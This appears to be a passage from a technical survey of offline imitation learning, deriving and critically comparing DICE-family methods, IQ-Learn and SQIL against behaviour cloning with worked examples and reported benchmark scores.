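RelaxDICE had a higher mean score than DemoDICE in 20 of the 22 settings, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation over five seeds. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of over 30%, but they calculate it using the better of two new methods in each setting. The second method, RelaxDICE-DRC, multiplies d^U by the estimated ratio d^E/d^U inside the penalty, so the learner stays close to an estimate of the expert's distribution instead of the poor data. It was the best method in 18 settings. Yu and colleagues chose its α and β by grid search, though,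 and they note that such tuning often requires expensive online samples.

DemoDICE's penalty can't explain much of the gap in these scores, because Yu and colleagues set α to 0.05, which divides the exponents by only 1.05. Their sensitivity test is better evidence for their argument. As they raised α from 0.05 to 0.5 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, DemoDICE's performance dropped significantly while RelaxDICE's hardly changed.

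The table also includes ratio-weighted BC, which is needed to measure what DemoDICE gains from fitting ν. DemoDICE did far better than ratio-weighted BC on Hopper and HalfCheetah. But ratio weighting made almost no difference to BC, which suggests that the discriminator barely separated expert transitions from random ones. The gradient penalty that kept the discriminator's output smooth may have weakened the separation. Because ν adds up pseudo-rewards over many steps, it could turn small differences into large ones. This would be a real benefit of using transitions, but a sharper discriminator might have provided some of the same improvement without ν.

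### Matching states without expert actions

A video of an expert shows the states but not the motor commands. Ma, Shen and colleagues designed SMODICE for such data, and describe it in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*. SMODICE tries to minimise the KL divergence between the learner's and the expert's state distributions, using the bound

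KL(d(s)‖d^E(s)) ≤ E_d[log(d^U(s)/d^E(s))] + KL(d(s,a)‖d^U(s,a)).

If the last term compared only states, the two sides would be equal. Comparing state-action pairs adds the average disagreement between the learner's actions and the recorded ones, which can't be negative. Minimising the right-hand side therefore rewards the learner for reaching the expert's states and penalises it for acting differently from the recordings.

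The pseudo-reward is now R(s) = log(d^E(s)/d^U(s)). SMODICE estimates it as DemoDICE does, but with a discriminator that takes only the state as input. (The paper's formula for the best discriminator has d^U in the numerator where d^E belongs, which would reverse the reward.) The remaining steps match DemoDICE with α = 0, so SMODICE also minimises a single convex function. The bound still holds for any f-divergence at least as large as the KL. The χ² divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², avoids the unstable exponentials and gives an explicit solution in the tabular case.

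The earlier example of a robot that can leave its course and return shows how SMODICE infers actions. Suppose R is 0.6 on course and −4 off course. Minimising the KL version of the loss makes the value of being on course about 2.5 higher than the value of being off course. The robot then stays on course with probability 0.90 at each step, and returns with the same probability if it leaves, even though the learner is given no expert actions.

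SMODICE can't do this when different actions lead to the same states. In the one-state example, every policy has the same state distribution, so SMODICE copies the recordings and chooses each action half the time. This limitation matters less for a robot whose next state reveals which action it took.

SMODICE doesn't use the expert's actions, so it can also learn from an expert with a different body. In a gridworld test by Ma and colleagues, the expert could move diagonally but the learner could not, and SMODICE still found the policy whose state distribution was as close as possible to the expert's. In another gridworld, it succeeded when the only expert data was a single goal state.

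### One problem behind the DICE methods

Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dual RL*, derive many of these algorithms from one problem. The learner chooses an occupancy measure d to maximise

E_d[r(s,a)] − αD_f(d‖d^O),

where d^O is a reference distribution, such as that of the recordings. Without the penalty, this is a linear programme, because both the return and the Bellman flow constraint are linear in d. With the penalty, it is a convex programme.

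There are two ways to impose the flow constraint. One is to fix a policy π and require, for every state-action pair,

d(s,a) = π(a|s)[(1 − γ)p₀(s) + γ Σ p(s|s',a')d(s',a')].

Giving each pair a multiplier Q(s,a) leads to

max over π, min over Q, of (1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + αE_O[f*((r(s,a) + γE[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a))/α)].

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, meaning that f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over all x. For the KL divergence, f*(y) = exp(y − 1).

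The alternative is to add up the constraints over the actions in each state. The policy disappears, each state has one multiplier V(s), and what remains is a single minimisation:

min over V of (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] + αE_O[f*((r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s))/α)],

with a small change to f* where it is needed to keep d from becoming negative.

The saddle point thus comes from the choice of constraint. Apart from the logarithm in its KL formula, ValueDICE has the first form, with a reward of zero, the expert data as reference and Q = −ν. IQ-Learn also has the first form. DemoDICE and SMODICE have the second form, with a log density ratio as the reward.

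This derivation shows that the earlier methods assume the supplementary data cover the expert data. If d^S is the distribution of the supplementary data, the log ratio of d^E to d^S is finite only if d^S is positive wherever d^E is. DemoDICE meets this condition by including the expert data in its reference distribution. But it still has the practical problem, described by Sikchi and colleagues, that a discriminator estimates the ratio badly when the two datasets hardly overlap. The value function then accumulates the discriminator's errors.

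### Matching mixtures without a discriminator

ReCOIL, the imitation method from *Dual RL*, avoids this ratio by adding the same supplementary data to both sides of the comparison. It matches

m·d + (1 − m)d^S to m·d^E + (1 − m)d^S,

where m is a fixed number between 0 and 1. As with ValueDICE's optional replay mixture, the optimum is still d = d^E, however poor the supplementary data are. With Δ = γE[Q(s',a')] − Q(s,a), the objective becomes

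max over π, min over Q, of m(1 − γ)E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + E_mix[f*(Δ)] − (1 − m)E_S[Δ],

where E_mix is an average over the mixture of expert and supplementary data. No term needs a discriminator.

With the KL divergence and Q = −ν, this is ValueDICE's mixture objective without the logarithm. ReCOIL extends the idea to other divergences and replaces the online buffer with recorded data. It still needs some coverage, because the KL or χ² divergence is infinite if the learner visits state-action pairs that appear in neither dataset.

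Sikchi and colleagues use the χ² divergence, for which the loss for Q is

m(E_{S,π}[Q(s,a)] − E_E[Q(s,a)]) + ¼E_mix[(γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a))²].

The first part raises Q on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the policy's actions in the supplementary states. The squared part keeps Q for each pair close to γ times Q for the next one, so a high score on the expert's path spreads back to actions that lead there. This loss isn't an exact rewriting of the objective, because the flow constraint would put the expert's states in the first average instead of the supplementary ones. Using the supplementary states gives Q a direct signal away from the expert's path as well.

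ReCOIL's practical algorithm avoids training a policy to maximise Q over all actions, because the policy could favour unrecorded actions whose values Q overestimates. Instead, it trains V(s) to be a soft maximum of Q over the recorded actions, uses V(s') in the squared term and obtains the policy by weighted BC. The theoretical objective is a saddle-point problem, and the practical algorithm is also not a single minimisation, since it alternates between minimising separate losses for Q and V. Sikchi and colleagues also derive a version with only V but leave investigating it to future work.

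In Sikchi and colleagues' offline tests, the learner had one labelled expert trajectory. For the walking robots below, the supplementary data consisted of a million random transitions and 30 expert trajectories. For the robotic hand tasks (Pen and Hammer), they mixed expert data with either human demonstrations or data labelled "cloned" in the D4RL benchmark. The scores are means over seven seeds.

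| Task | ReCOIL | SMODICE | BC on all the data | BC on expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97.9 | 60.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 | −0.9 |
| Walker2d | 83.2 | 107.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Ant | 67.1 | −6.1 | 35.4 | 0.9 |
| Pen, cloned | 95.0 | −3.4 | 34.9 | 14.0 |
| Pen, human | 103.7 | −2.2 | 90.8 | 13.8 |
| Hammer, human | 125.2 | −0.1 | 122.6 | 0.2 |

ReCOIL did best on most tasks. On the hand tasks with human data, BC on all the recordings did nearly as well as ReCOIL, while SMODICE learned nothing. The recordings therefore contained enough good behaviour, and SMODICE's weights must have made them less useful. Sikchi and colleagues suggest that SMODICE's discriminator overfits on these high-dimensional tasks.

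They did not run DemoDICE because SMODICE had outperformed it in Ma and colleagues' experiments. ReCOIL's ranking above DemoDICE is therefore indirect, and SMODICE's scores vary too much between tasks for it to be reliable.

BC on the expert trajectory scored very poorly in the tests by Yu and colleagues and by Sikchi and colleagues, unlike Li and Xu's regularised BC. The expert data in those tests differed from Li and Xu's, but the low scores don't show how much a well-tuned BC could learn from the same trajectory.

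### A simpler competitor: weighting BC

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022) introduce DWBC in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*. The method trains a discriminator and a policy together and uses the discriminator's outputs to weight the BC loss. It needs no value function or reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues report higher returns and faster training than their baselines.

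*Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023), which builds on DWBC, gives the discriminator's loss as

ηE_E[−log D] + E_U[−log(1 − D)] − ηE_E[−log(1 − D)].

The last term corrects for expert behaviour in the unlabelled data. The middle term treats all unlabelled pairs as non-expert, so it penalises the discriminator for giving expert pairs high scores. If η is the share of expert behaviour in these data, the last term cancels this penalty on average. When D depends only on the state and action, its best value is ηd^E/d^U, the probability that an unlabelled pair came from the expert.

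In the earlier example of 601 trajectories, 101 were from the expert but only one was labelled. If expert and random pairs don't overlap, the ideal DWBC discriminator outputs 1 on all 101 and 0 on the rest. These weights are proportional to the exact density ratio, so any advantage over ratio-weighted BC must come from training on finite data. Memorisation remains a danger, because with η = 101/601 a flexible network can send the loss to minus infinity by outputting 1 only on the labelled trajectory.

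DWBC also gives its discriminator the policy's log-probability for the recorded action. *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* argues that with this input the discriminator may fail to estimate the state-action distribution. In that paper's experiments, the ratio-weighted method WBCU did well with supplementary data from a noisy expert and with data from a full replay buffer, while DemoDICE and DWBC each did well with only one of the two. Ratio weighting had been nearly useless in Yu and colleagues' tests, so its success probably depends on the data and on how the discriminator is trained.

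According to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), discriminators tend to become biased when the supplementary data greatly outnumber the expert data. The paper proposes an additional regularisation term to correct this. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) criticises the weights even when the discriminator is accurate, because good behaviour that differs from the expert's receives a low weight and the learner makes little use of it. It instead gives high weights to actions that improve on the current policy. This requires bi-level optimisation, in which one problem trains the policy for given weights and another adjusts the weights to improve the resulting policy.

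### Learning from demonstrations to avoid

Some supplementary data may carry a label that says they are bad, such as recordings of unsafe lane changes. DemoDICE has no way to use this information. ContraDICE, which Hoang, Mai and colleagues introduced in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, minimises

KL(d‖d^G) − αKL(d‖d^B),

where d^G and d^B are the distributions of the good and bad demonstrations. Rewriting both terms relative to all the good and unlabelled data, with distribution d^U, gives

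(1 − α)KL(d‖d^U) − E_d[Ψ(s,a)], where Ψ = log(d^G/d^U) − α log(d^B/d^U).

This is convex in d when α is at most 1. At α = 1 the KL term disappears, leaving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with Ψ as the reward.

ContraDICE can favor an action more strongly than the good demonstrations do. In the one-state example, suppose the good demonstrations take the first action 90% of the time and the bad ones take both equally often. With α = 0.5, the solution takes the first action 99% of the time. A larger α strengthens this effect and also magnifies errors in the two discriminators, because the weights depend on exp(Ψ/(1 − α)).

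Hoang and colleagues derive a saddle-point objective in π and Q, add an entropy term, and replace its unstable exponential with a straight-line lower bound. They then eliminate the policy, which leaves a convex function of Q alone:

(1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] − E_U[exp(Ψ/(1 − α))(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])],

where V is a soft maximum of Q weighted by the recorded action frequencies.

The loss is convex, but in general it has no minimum when α is positive. Adding a constant c to every Q-value also adds c to V and changes the loss by (1 − γ)c(1 − E_U[exp(Ψ/(1 − α))]). In the one-state example, if the good and unlabelled data together contain both actions equally often, the average of the exponential is 1.64, so the loss falls without bound as c increases. Hoang and colleagues add a squared penalty on Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], which they describe as a way to enhance stability, but it also determines where the minimum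 lies. With the penalty, the loss is still convex in Q for fixed V, but not necessarily once V depends on Q. In practice, ContraDICE alternates between two convex problems, one for Q and one for V, and then trains the policy by weighted BC.

The offline tests used 18 datasets and five seeds. The learner had one good trajectory, a large unlabelled set that included some expert trajectories, and, on the walking tasks, ten bad trajectories.

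| Method | Uses labelled bad data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ContraDICE | Yes | 94.1 |
| ContraDICE with α = 0 | No | 78.8 |
| ReCOIL | No | 56.6 |
| BC on unlabelled data | No | 26.4 |
| SMODICE | No | 21.2 |
| BC on the good trajectory | No | 2.9 |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence because they differ only in their use of the bad data. ContraDICE's margin over ReCOIL is less certain. On HalfCheetah with random data and 30 hidden expert trajectories, Hoang and colleagues report 2.0 for ReCOIL, while Sikchi and colleagues reported 76.9 on a dataset with the same composition. The two papers roughly agree on SMODICE's scores for the walking robots, so the data alone are unlikely to explain the difference. ContraDICE also had an advantage because Hoang and colleagues chose its α separately for each task.

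### Combining a fast expert with a safe one

*DexDICE* addresses a different conflict, between fast demonstrations that may be unsafe and safe ones that may be slow. A penalty for differing from the safe expert, as in DemoDICE, would also make the learner slow, so DexDICE uses the safe demonstrations only to determine where the learner may go. It minimises KL(d‖d^P), where d^P is the distribution of the fast demonstrations, and allows d to cover only pairs that the safe expert might visit.

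This requirement resembles RelaxDICE's idea of staying where there are data, but it puts no bound on how often the learner visits a permitted pair. A multiplier λ enforces it, giving the single convex problem

min over ν and λ of E_U[exp(A − 1)] + (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀)] − λ,

where A = log(d^P/d^U) + γE[ν(s')] − ν(s) + λ·1_S(s,a),

and 1_S is 1 on safe pairs and 0 elsewhere. The multiplier makes the weight on a safe pair e^λ times larger. For any finite λ, unsafe pairs from the fast demonstrations still have some weight, so the optimisation can only approach an exact constraint as λ grows.

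A discriminator estimates which pairs are safe, with a threshold low enough to reject at most about 1% of the safe demonstrations. If the discriminator is accurate and the other assumptions hold, the ideal solution has a high probability of avoiding every unsafe pair. The guarantee doesn't cover the final policy. Weighted BC fits that policy as a Gaussian distribution, so it gives some probability to every action.

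Seo, Shyn and colleagues tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks, with ten trajectories from each expert and a larger unlabelled set. DexDICE met the safety limit on 31 tasks and had the best return among the safe methods on 19, counting ties. A version of DemoDICE that penalises distance from the safe expert met the limit on 32 tasks but had the best safe return on nine. DexDICE therefore improved return but not safety. On 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks, for instance, the average normalised return was 0.37 for DexDICE and 0.27 for this version of DemoDICE.

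They also trained a real mobile robot offline on 114 human-driven episodes, ten of them fast and ten safe. In ten trials, DexDICE reached the goal every time without coming too close to an obstacle, and took 16.9 seconds on average. A second version of DemoDICE, which also used the unlabelled data, succeeded in eight trials and was too close to an obstacle 0.69% of the time. BC on the safe demonstrations also succeeded in eight but took 36 seconds. Ten trials are too few to distinguish success rates of 80% and 100%, but BC was clearly slower.

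### Using data from another robot

If the target robot has few good recordings, another robot may have more. To use them, AdaptDICE, the method of Chu and colleagues, first runs DemoDICE on this source robot, which yields a Q-function and a density ratio w_src. It then learns a map G from target states to source states and a map H from target state-action pairs to source actions. These maps minimise the average of

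|r(s,a) + γE[Q_src(G(s'),H(s',a'))] − Q_src(G(s),H(s,a))|,

where r is the target robot's pseudo-reward. Good maps make the source Q-function satisfy its usual equation on the target robot's transitions. This doesn't guarantee that they pair up corresponding movements, since several maps may satisfy the equation equally well.

The policy is trained by weighted BC, with weights

b·w_src(G(s),H(s,a)) + (1 − b)w_tar(s,a),

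where w_tar is the target robot's own DemoDICE ratio and b is between 0 and 1. Chu and colleagues prove that choosing whichever ratio has the smaller average error gives an error no larger than the better of the two. But this requires knowing the correct ratio. In practice, AdaptDICE uses the current w_tar in its place, so the "error" of the target ratio measures only how much w_tar has changed since the previous update. As w_tar settles down, b moves towards zero, even if w_tar has settled on the wrong answer.

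AdaptDICE uses DemoDICE's loss for ν, which remains convex, but finding the maps is not a convex problem in general. The maps also depend on the current policy, so AdaptDICE has to alternate between updating the maps and updating the policy.

On HalfCheetah, the source ratio alone had an average return of −2.0, no better than the target ratio alone, which had also failed. AdaptDICE's success there must have come from some combination of the two, but the experiment doesn't show how. When Chu and colleagues gave SMODICE the source expert's trajectories and the target robot's recordings, it averaged 2047 on Hopper, not far below AdaptDICE, but only 86 on Ant, far below AdaptDICE.

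## IQ-Learn: one Q-function for both policy and reward

DemoDICE and its successors solve for an occupancy measure and then fit a policy to it. IQ-Learn, the method of Garg and colleagues, trains one soft Q-function and derives the policy directly from it. It needs only expert data, and with discrete actions, training does not require solving a saddle-point problem. Its offline loss is the BC loss plus one extra term, so comparing it with BC means examining the effect of that term.

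### From two functions to one

The starting point is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour:

max over r, min over π, of E_E[r(s,a)] − E_π[r(s,a)] − H(π) − ψ(r).

Here H(π) = E_π[−log π(a|s)] is the policy's average entropy and ψ is a convex penalty on the reward. The minimisation finds the policy that does best under r, with entropy counting as a bonus. The maximisation finds a reward under which the expert beats that policy by as much as possible. Without ψ, scaling up r could widen the gap without limit. Ho and Ermon had shown that swapping the two steps gives an equivalent problem, in which the policy minimises a distance between d^π and d^E that depends on ψ, minus the policy's entropy. This is occupancy matching with an entropy bonus, as in GAIL.

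Garg and colleagues make two substitutions. The first replaces the reward with the inverse soft Bellman operator, r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. For a fixed policy, every reward corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so this loses nothing. It also simplifies the learner's part of the objective:

E_π[r] + H(π) = E_π[Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − γV(s')] = E_π[V(s) − γV(s')] = (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].

The last step is the telescoping sum from ValueDICE, and it removes the average over the learner's occupancy in the same way. If the penalty has the form ψ(r) = E_E[r − φ(r)], with φ a concave function, what remains is

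J(π,Q) = E_E[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].

This is still a saddle-point problem, with Q maximising and π minimising. The second substitution removes the policy. Write π_Q for the policy proportional to exp Q. For any policy π,

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a) − KL(π‖π_Q),

where the KL divergence compares the two policies' action probabilities in state s. V is therefore highest when π = π_Q. Raising V lowers the second term of J, and it also lowers the first term if φ never decreases. The best response to any Q is thus π_Q in every state, and the problem becomes

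max over Q of J*(Q) = E_E[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a).

ValueDICE must find its policy by gradient steps, which may be wrong when ν is inaccurate, whereas IQ-Learn calculates the exact policy for its current Q.

J* is concave in Q when φ is concave and nondecreasing. The soft value V is convex in Q, so −V and the implicit reward Q − γE[V(s')] are both concave. Applying φ to the reward preserves its concavity.

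### Choosing the penalty on the reward

Different choices of φ, or of limits on r, correspond to different distances between the occupancies. Garg and colleagues recommend three.

| Property of the reward | Distance |
|---|---|
| Bounded size | Total variation |
| Limited steepness | Wasserstein-1 (Earth-Mover) |
| Small squared size | χ² |

Most of their experiments use the χ² divergence, for which φ(r) = r − r²/(4α). Completing the square shows what this does:

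φ(r) = α − (r − 2α)²/(4α).

The first term of J* therefore pulls the implicit reward of every expert pair towards 2α, while the start-state term pulls values down. The two terms balance at the optimum, where r = 2α(1 − d^π/d^E). This reward is zero where the learner visits a pair as often as the expert, negative where it visits the pair more often, and never above 2α.

With χ², one condition of the concavity proof fails, because φ decreases once r exceeds 2α. Garg and colleagues show that the saddle point still exists, but J* need not be concave everywhere. In a tabular problem, every point where the gradient of J* vanishes is still a global maximum. This follows from writing the objective in terms of r instead of Q. The start-state term is minus the best entropy-regularised return, which is the maximum of functions that are linear in r, so the objective is concave in r for any concave φ.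 The map between Q and r is smooth and invertible, so points with zero gradient in Q correspond to points with zero gradient in r, which are global maxima. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, as with DemoDICE.

The entropy bonus also keeps the optimal policy from matching the expert exactly. In the one-state example with γ = 0, where the expert takes the first action 90% of the time, the exact solution takes it 78% of the time with α = 0.5 and 89% with α = 10. Reducing the entropy weight has the same effect as raising α, and Garg and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in their offline tests.

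Garg and colleagues compared several divergences offline on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with one expert trajectory and ten seeds. The χ², Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger divergences performed about equally well, and KL did worse. They also compared ways of writing the KL divergence that ValueDICE minimises. The Donsker–Varadhan formula, which gives biased gradients, did about as well as a version they had designed to remove the bias. The bias that critics of ValueDICE complained about therefore made little difference, at least on this task.

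The standard f-divergence form of the same KL did noticeably worse than either. It gives even a perfect imitator a reward of −1 at each step. Terminal states have a value of zero, so Q has to change with the number of steps left in the episode. This would make Q harder for a network to fit and may explain the poor result.

### The offline loss

The start-state term can be awkward in practice. Garg and colleagues found that estimating it from starting states alone led to overfitting, so they use the telescoping sum in reverse. Because V depends only on the state, the average of V(s) − γV(s') equals (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] under any valid occupancy measure, not just the learner's. Online, they take half of each batch from the learner's replay buffer and half from the expert data. Offline, they use the expert data alone. With the χ² penalty, the terms in γV(s') outside the square cancel, and the offline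 problem is to minimise

E_E[V(s) − Q(s,a)] + (1/4α)E_E[(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])²].

For discrete actions, Q(s,a) − V(s) = log π(a|s), so this equals

E_E[−log π(a|s)] + (1/4α)E_E[r(s,a)²].

The first term is the BC loss. The second penalises the implicit reward of the expert's own transitions. Garg and colleagues note that their loss matches that of conservative Q-learning (an offline reinforcement learning method) when all rewards are set to zero, and that it resembles an earlier regularised form of BC.

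In a tabular problem with a deterministic expert, the penalty leaves the optimum the same as BC's for every γ and α. This is derived here from the offline loss and is not a theorem in the IQ-Learn paper. Suppose Q is 0 for the recorded action in each recorded state and −M for every other action, and terminal states have a value of zero. With two actions, M = 5 and γ = 0.99, the soft value of a recorded state is log(1 + e^−5), or 0.0067. The BC loss is also 0.0067, and the squared implicit reward is about 0.00004. Both terms approach zero as M grows. Neither can be negative, so no Q-function does better, and any Q-function whose loss is close to zero must give a policy that puts nearly all its probability on the expert's actions.

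The agreement goes further than the optimum. Adding the same number to every Q-value in a state changes V(s) but leaves the policy alone. For any policy π, however bad, one can choose these numbers so that

V(s) = −log π(a_E|s) + γE[V(s')]

in every recorded state, where a_E is the expert's action. The implicit reward of every expert pair is then exactly zero. The penalty therefore doesn't favour one policy over another in this setting, and minimising over the free numbers leaves the BC loss and nothing else.

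If the expert is stochastic, the data may contain two actions in the same state. Both then share one free number, and the penalty generally can't be zero for both. In the one-state example it would be zero only if the two actions were equally likely, which is why IQ-Learn with α = 0.5 chose the first action 78% of the time, while BC would choose it 90% of the time. Here the penalty does change the policy, but it moves it away from the expert. In environments with continuous states, finite recordings rarely contain the same state twice, so the data look as if they came from a deterministic expert even when they didn't.

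When transitions are random, training adds γ² times the variance of V(s') to the penalty, because it squares an estimate based on one recorded next state. This extra term favours values that are the same for all possible next states. It doesn't change the optimum for a deterministic expert, because V can be close to zero in every state.

### What the penalty can add with a neural network

A network can't set V independently for each state, because the same weights produce both the policy and V, so the penalty can affect the policy. Under the equation for V(s) above, the network has to learn a soft value for each state that equals the discounted sum of the BC losses on the expert's later actions. This is a second prediction task, which links each state to what follows it. It may help the network learn useful features from few recordings, or it may only make overfitting harder.

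Garg and colleagues tested this link by setting γ to zero in an offline run on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. The penalty then becomes Q(s,a)², which keeps the score of the expert's action near zero without using the next state. Training was stable and converged with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0 the returns fell sharply as training continued. Connecting successive states therefore helped here, but this was one simple task with one expert trajectory, and ValueDICE with γ = 0 had performed well on MuJoCo in Li and Xu's experiments.

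Like ValueDICE's objective, the offline loss includes Q-values only at recorded states and recorded next states, so the learner can't learn from it how to recover from a mistake. Garg and colleagues saw this in LunarLander when they started the lander near the top left of the screen, while the expert data began at the top centre. After offline training, the lander typically flew out of the frame. With online training, it learned to move to the centre and then land as the expert did, with an average return of 250 from ten demonstrations.

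The paper's Loop MDP, a task with three states and 100 steps, illustrates the same point, although the paper presents it as a benefit of methods that take transitions into account. The first action leads to a side state half the time, and the right action there returns the learner to the expert's path. The one recorded trajectory never visits the side state. BC scored 54 out of 100, while online IQ-Learn, which could visit the side state and find out where its actions led, scored 100. The offline loss contains nothing about that state, so a tabular learner trained on it would have no more information about the state than BC.

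### SQIL, a precursor with constant rewards

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, had already combined BC with a penalty on the implicit reward, which they credit to Piot, Geist and Pietquin (2014). SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) runs ordinary soft Q-learning but assigns a reward of 1 to every expert transition and 0 to every transition from the learner's own rollouts. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both. SQIL has no discriminator, but it needs rollouts.

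Its connection with BC comes from expanding the squared error on the expert data. Since r = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')] for the implicit reward,

½E_E[(r − 1)²] = E_E[−log π(a|s)] + ½E_E[r²] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)] + ½.

The first two terms on the right are IQ-Learn's offline loss with α = ½. The two methods therefore differ in that IQ-Learn cancels the start-state term, while SQIL keeps it and relies on the zero rewards for rollouts to hold values down.

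This explains why SQIL doesn't work offline. Without rollouts, a Q-function can exactly fit a reward of 1 on every expert transition while giving all the actions in a state the same value, and the resulting policy chooses actions at random. Garg and colleagues tried SQIL offline and report that it was not competitive.

The penalty does more with rollouts than it can in offline IQ-Learn. Reddy and colleagues explain that it spreads the high values of the expert's actions to nearby states, so a learner that has strayed prefers actions that lead back. But their penalty covers the states the learner reaches as well as those in the expert data. They tested SQIL only online, on image-based games and simulated robots, where it outperformed BC and performed comparably to GAIL. In one test, the car in a racing game started at right angles to the track, a position missing from the expert data.

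As a SQIL learner improves, its rollouts look more like the expert's, so the same behaviour receives a reward of 1 in one half of the batch and 0 in the other. Reddy and colleagues found that this did no harm if they stopped training once the squared error had settled. Garg and colleagues object that the training target keeps shifting with the samples, so SQIL has no fixed point to converge to.

### Continuous actions bring back a second network

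When actions are continuous, V(s) is the logarithm of an integral of exp Q over all actions, which usually takes too much computation to calculate. Garg and colleagues therefore train a separate policy network to approximate π_Q, using the update from soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This update trains the policy to maximise the average of Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) for the current Q. They then estimate V from actions sampled from the policy.

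IQ-Learn loses its exact link with BC here. Using the earlier identity for V, the first term of the offline loss becomes

E_E[−log π_Q(a|s)] − E_E[KL(π‖π_Q)].

An update to Q can now reduce the loss by moving π_Q away from the current policy. The next policy update moves the policy back towards π_Q, so the problem again has a saddle point. In practice, the Q update raises the value of the expert's action and lowers the value of the actions the policy has just sampled, much as a discriminator would.

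Garg and colleagues argue that this is still safer than ValueDICE. For a given Q, the policy has a fixed target, π_Q, which doesn't depend on the expert data. Each SAC update moves the policy towards π_Q, so they conclude that enough updates guarantee convergence. ValueDICE instead follows the gradient of the shared objective, which can lead away from π_Q when the implicit rewards lie in the range where φ decreases. The convergence argument assumes an exact policy update, but a Gaussian policy network can't match π_Q when Q has two separate peaks, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right. O-NAIL uses a similar policy update.

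The tabular argument about the optimum also changes, because a probability density can be arbitrarily high and −log π(a|s) therefore has no lower bound. With a deterministic expert, the BC loss keeps falling as the policy narrows. The results of both BC and IQ-Learn then depend on constraints such as a minimum variance and on when training stops.

### Offline results

The main offline tests used three simple tasks with discrete actions: CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which a two-link arm must swing itself up. Garg and colleagues used 1 to 15 trajectories from a trained expert, keeping every fifth step on LunarLander and every twentieth on the other two. They evaluated each trained policy over 300 episodes and repeated the experiment with ten seeds. They compared IQ-Learn with BC, ValueDICE, EDM and AVRIL, which infers a range of plausible rewards and policies.

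IQ-Learn clearly outperformed all of them on every task, getting higher returns and needing fewer trajectories. With one trajectory, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole. These results are offline evidence that IQ-Learn can beat BC. Because the actions are discrete, the experiments test the version without a saddle point.

The comparison with BC calls for caution for two reasons. First, IQ-Learn uses more of the subsampled data. Each retained transition includes a next state, but subsampling removes the recorded action for most of these next states. BC can't train on a state without its action, while IQ-Learn's penalty also trains the network on the next states. Second, Li and Xu closed the gap between BC and ValueDICE on MuJoCo with a little weight decay. A regularised BC baseline would show whether IQ-Learn's advantage depends on its particular penalty.

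In a harder offline test, a simulated arm had to reach a target that was in a different position each time. An expert scores about 990 on average.

| Expert demonstrations | IQ-Learn offline | IQ-Learn online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |
| 50 | not reported | 926 |

BC averaged 325 with 50 demonstrations, and GAIL averaged 440. Only the online version of IQ-Learn matched these scores with five demonstrations, though Garg and colleagues state the result without that qualification. The fair comparison for BC is with offline IQ-Learn, which needed 20 demonstrations to reach the score that BC reached with 50. This still favours IQ-Learn, but neither method came near the expert's score.

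### Results that used the environment

IQ-Learn's best-known scores come from online training. The table below gives the average returns Garg and colleagues report on the MuJoCo robots with one complete expert trajectory. Every method in the table, apart from the expert, learned by imitation with rollouts.

| Robot | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3253 | 3305 | 3312 | 3546 | 3533 |
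| HalfCheetah | 3080 | 4081 | 3836 | 5077 | 5098 |
| Walker | 4014 | 4108 | 3843 | 5134 | 5275 |
| Ant | 2299 | 1438 | 1806 | 4363 | 4700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5227 | 5313 |

The large difference on Humanoid shows that IQ-Learn is a strong online method. It is not evidence about offline learning, because the rollouts provide information missing from the expert data. It also does not show that removing the saddle point caused the improvement, because these robots have continuous actions and IQ-Learn trained a policy network alongside Q. The demonstrations also came from experts trained with SAC, which may have hurt ValueDICE, as in the HalfCheetah tests by Sun and colleagues.

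With ten trajectories, IQ-Learn again performed at about the expert's level on all five robots, while BC averaged 1345 on Hopper and 2057 on Humanoid. This BC baseline was weak compared with those of Kostrikov and colleagues and of Li and Xu. The experts differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the low BC score on Hopper is probably due more to this particular baseline than to the limits of BC.

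IQ-Learn also trained online on Atari games, with images as input and 20 expert demonstrations. It scored 19 on Pong against the expert's 21, 807 on Space Invaders against 823, and 3025 on BeamRider against 4295. On Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, its normalised scores were three to seven times SQIL's. GAIL and ValueDICE were still close to random after a million steps. Because Atari actions are discrete, these experiments test the single-function version, which the MuJoCo experiments do not, but they still use rollouts.

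A variant of IQ-Learn uses the expert's states but not the expert's actions. Its objective replaces the expert's action in each state with one drawn from the current policy. After online training on Hopper, its average return was 3465 with ten demonstrations, close to the expert's, but only 2507 with one.

### The same penalty in language models

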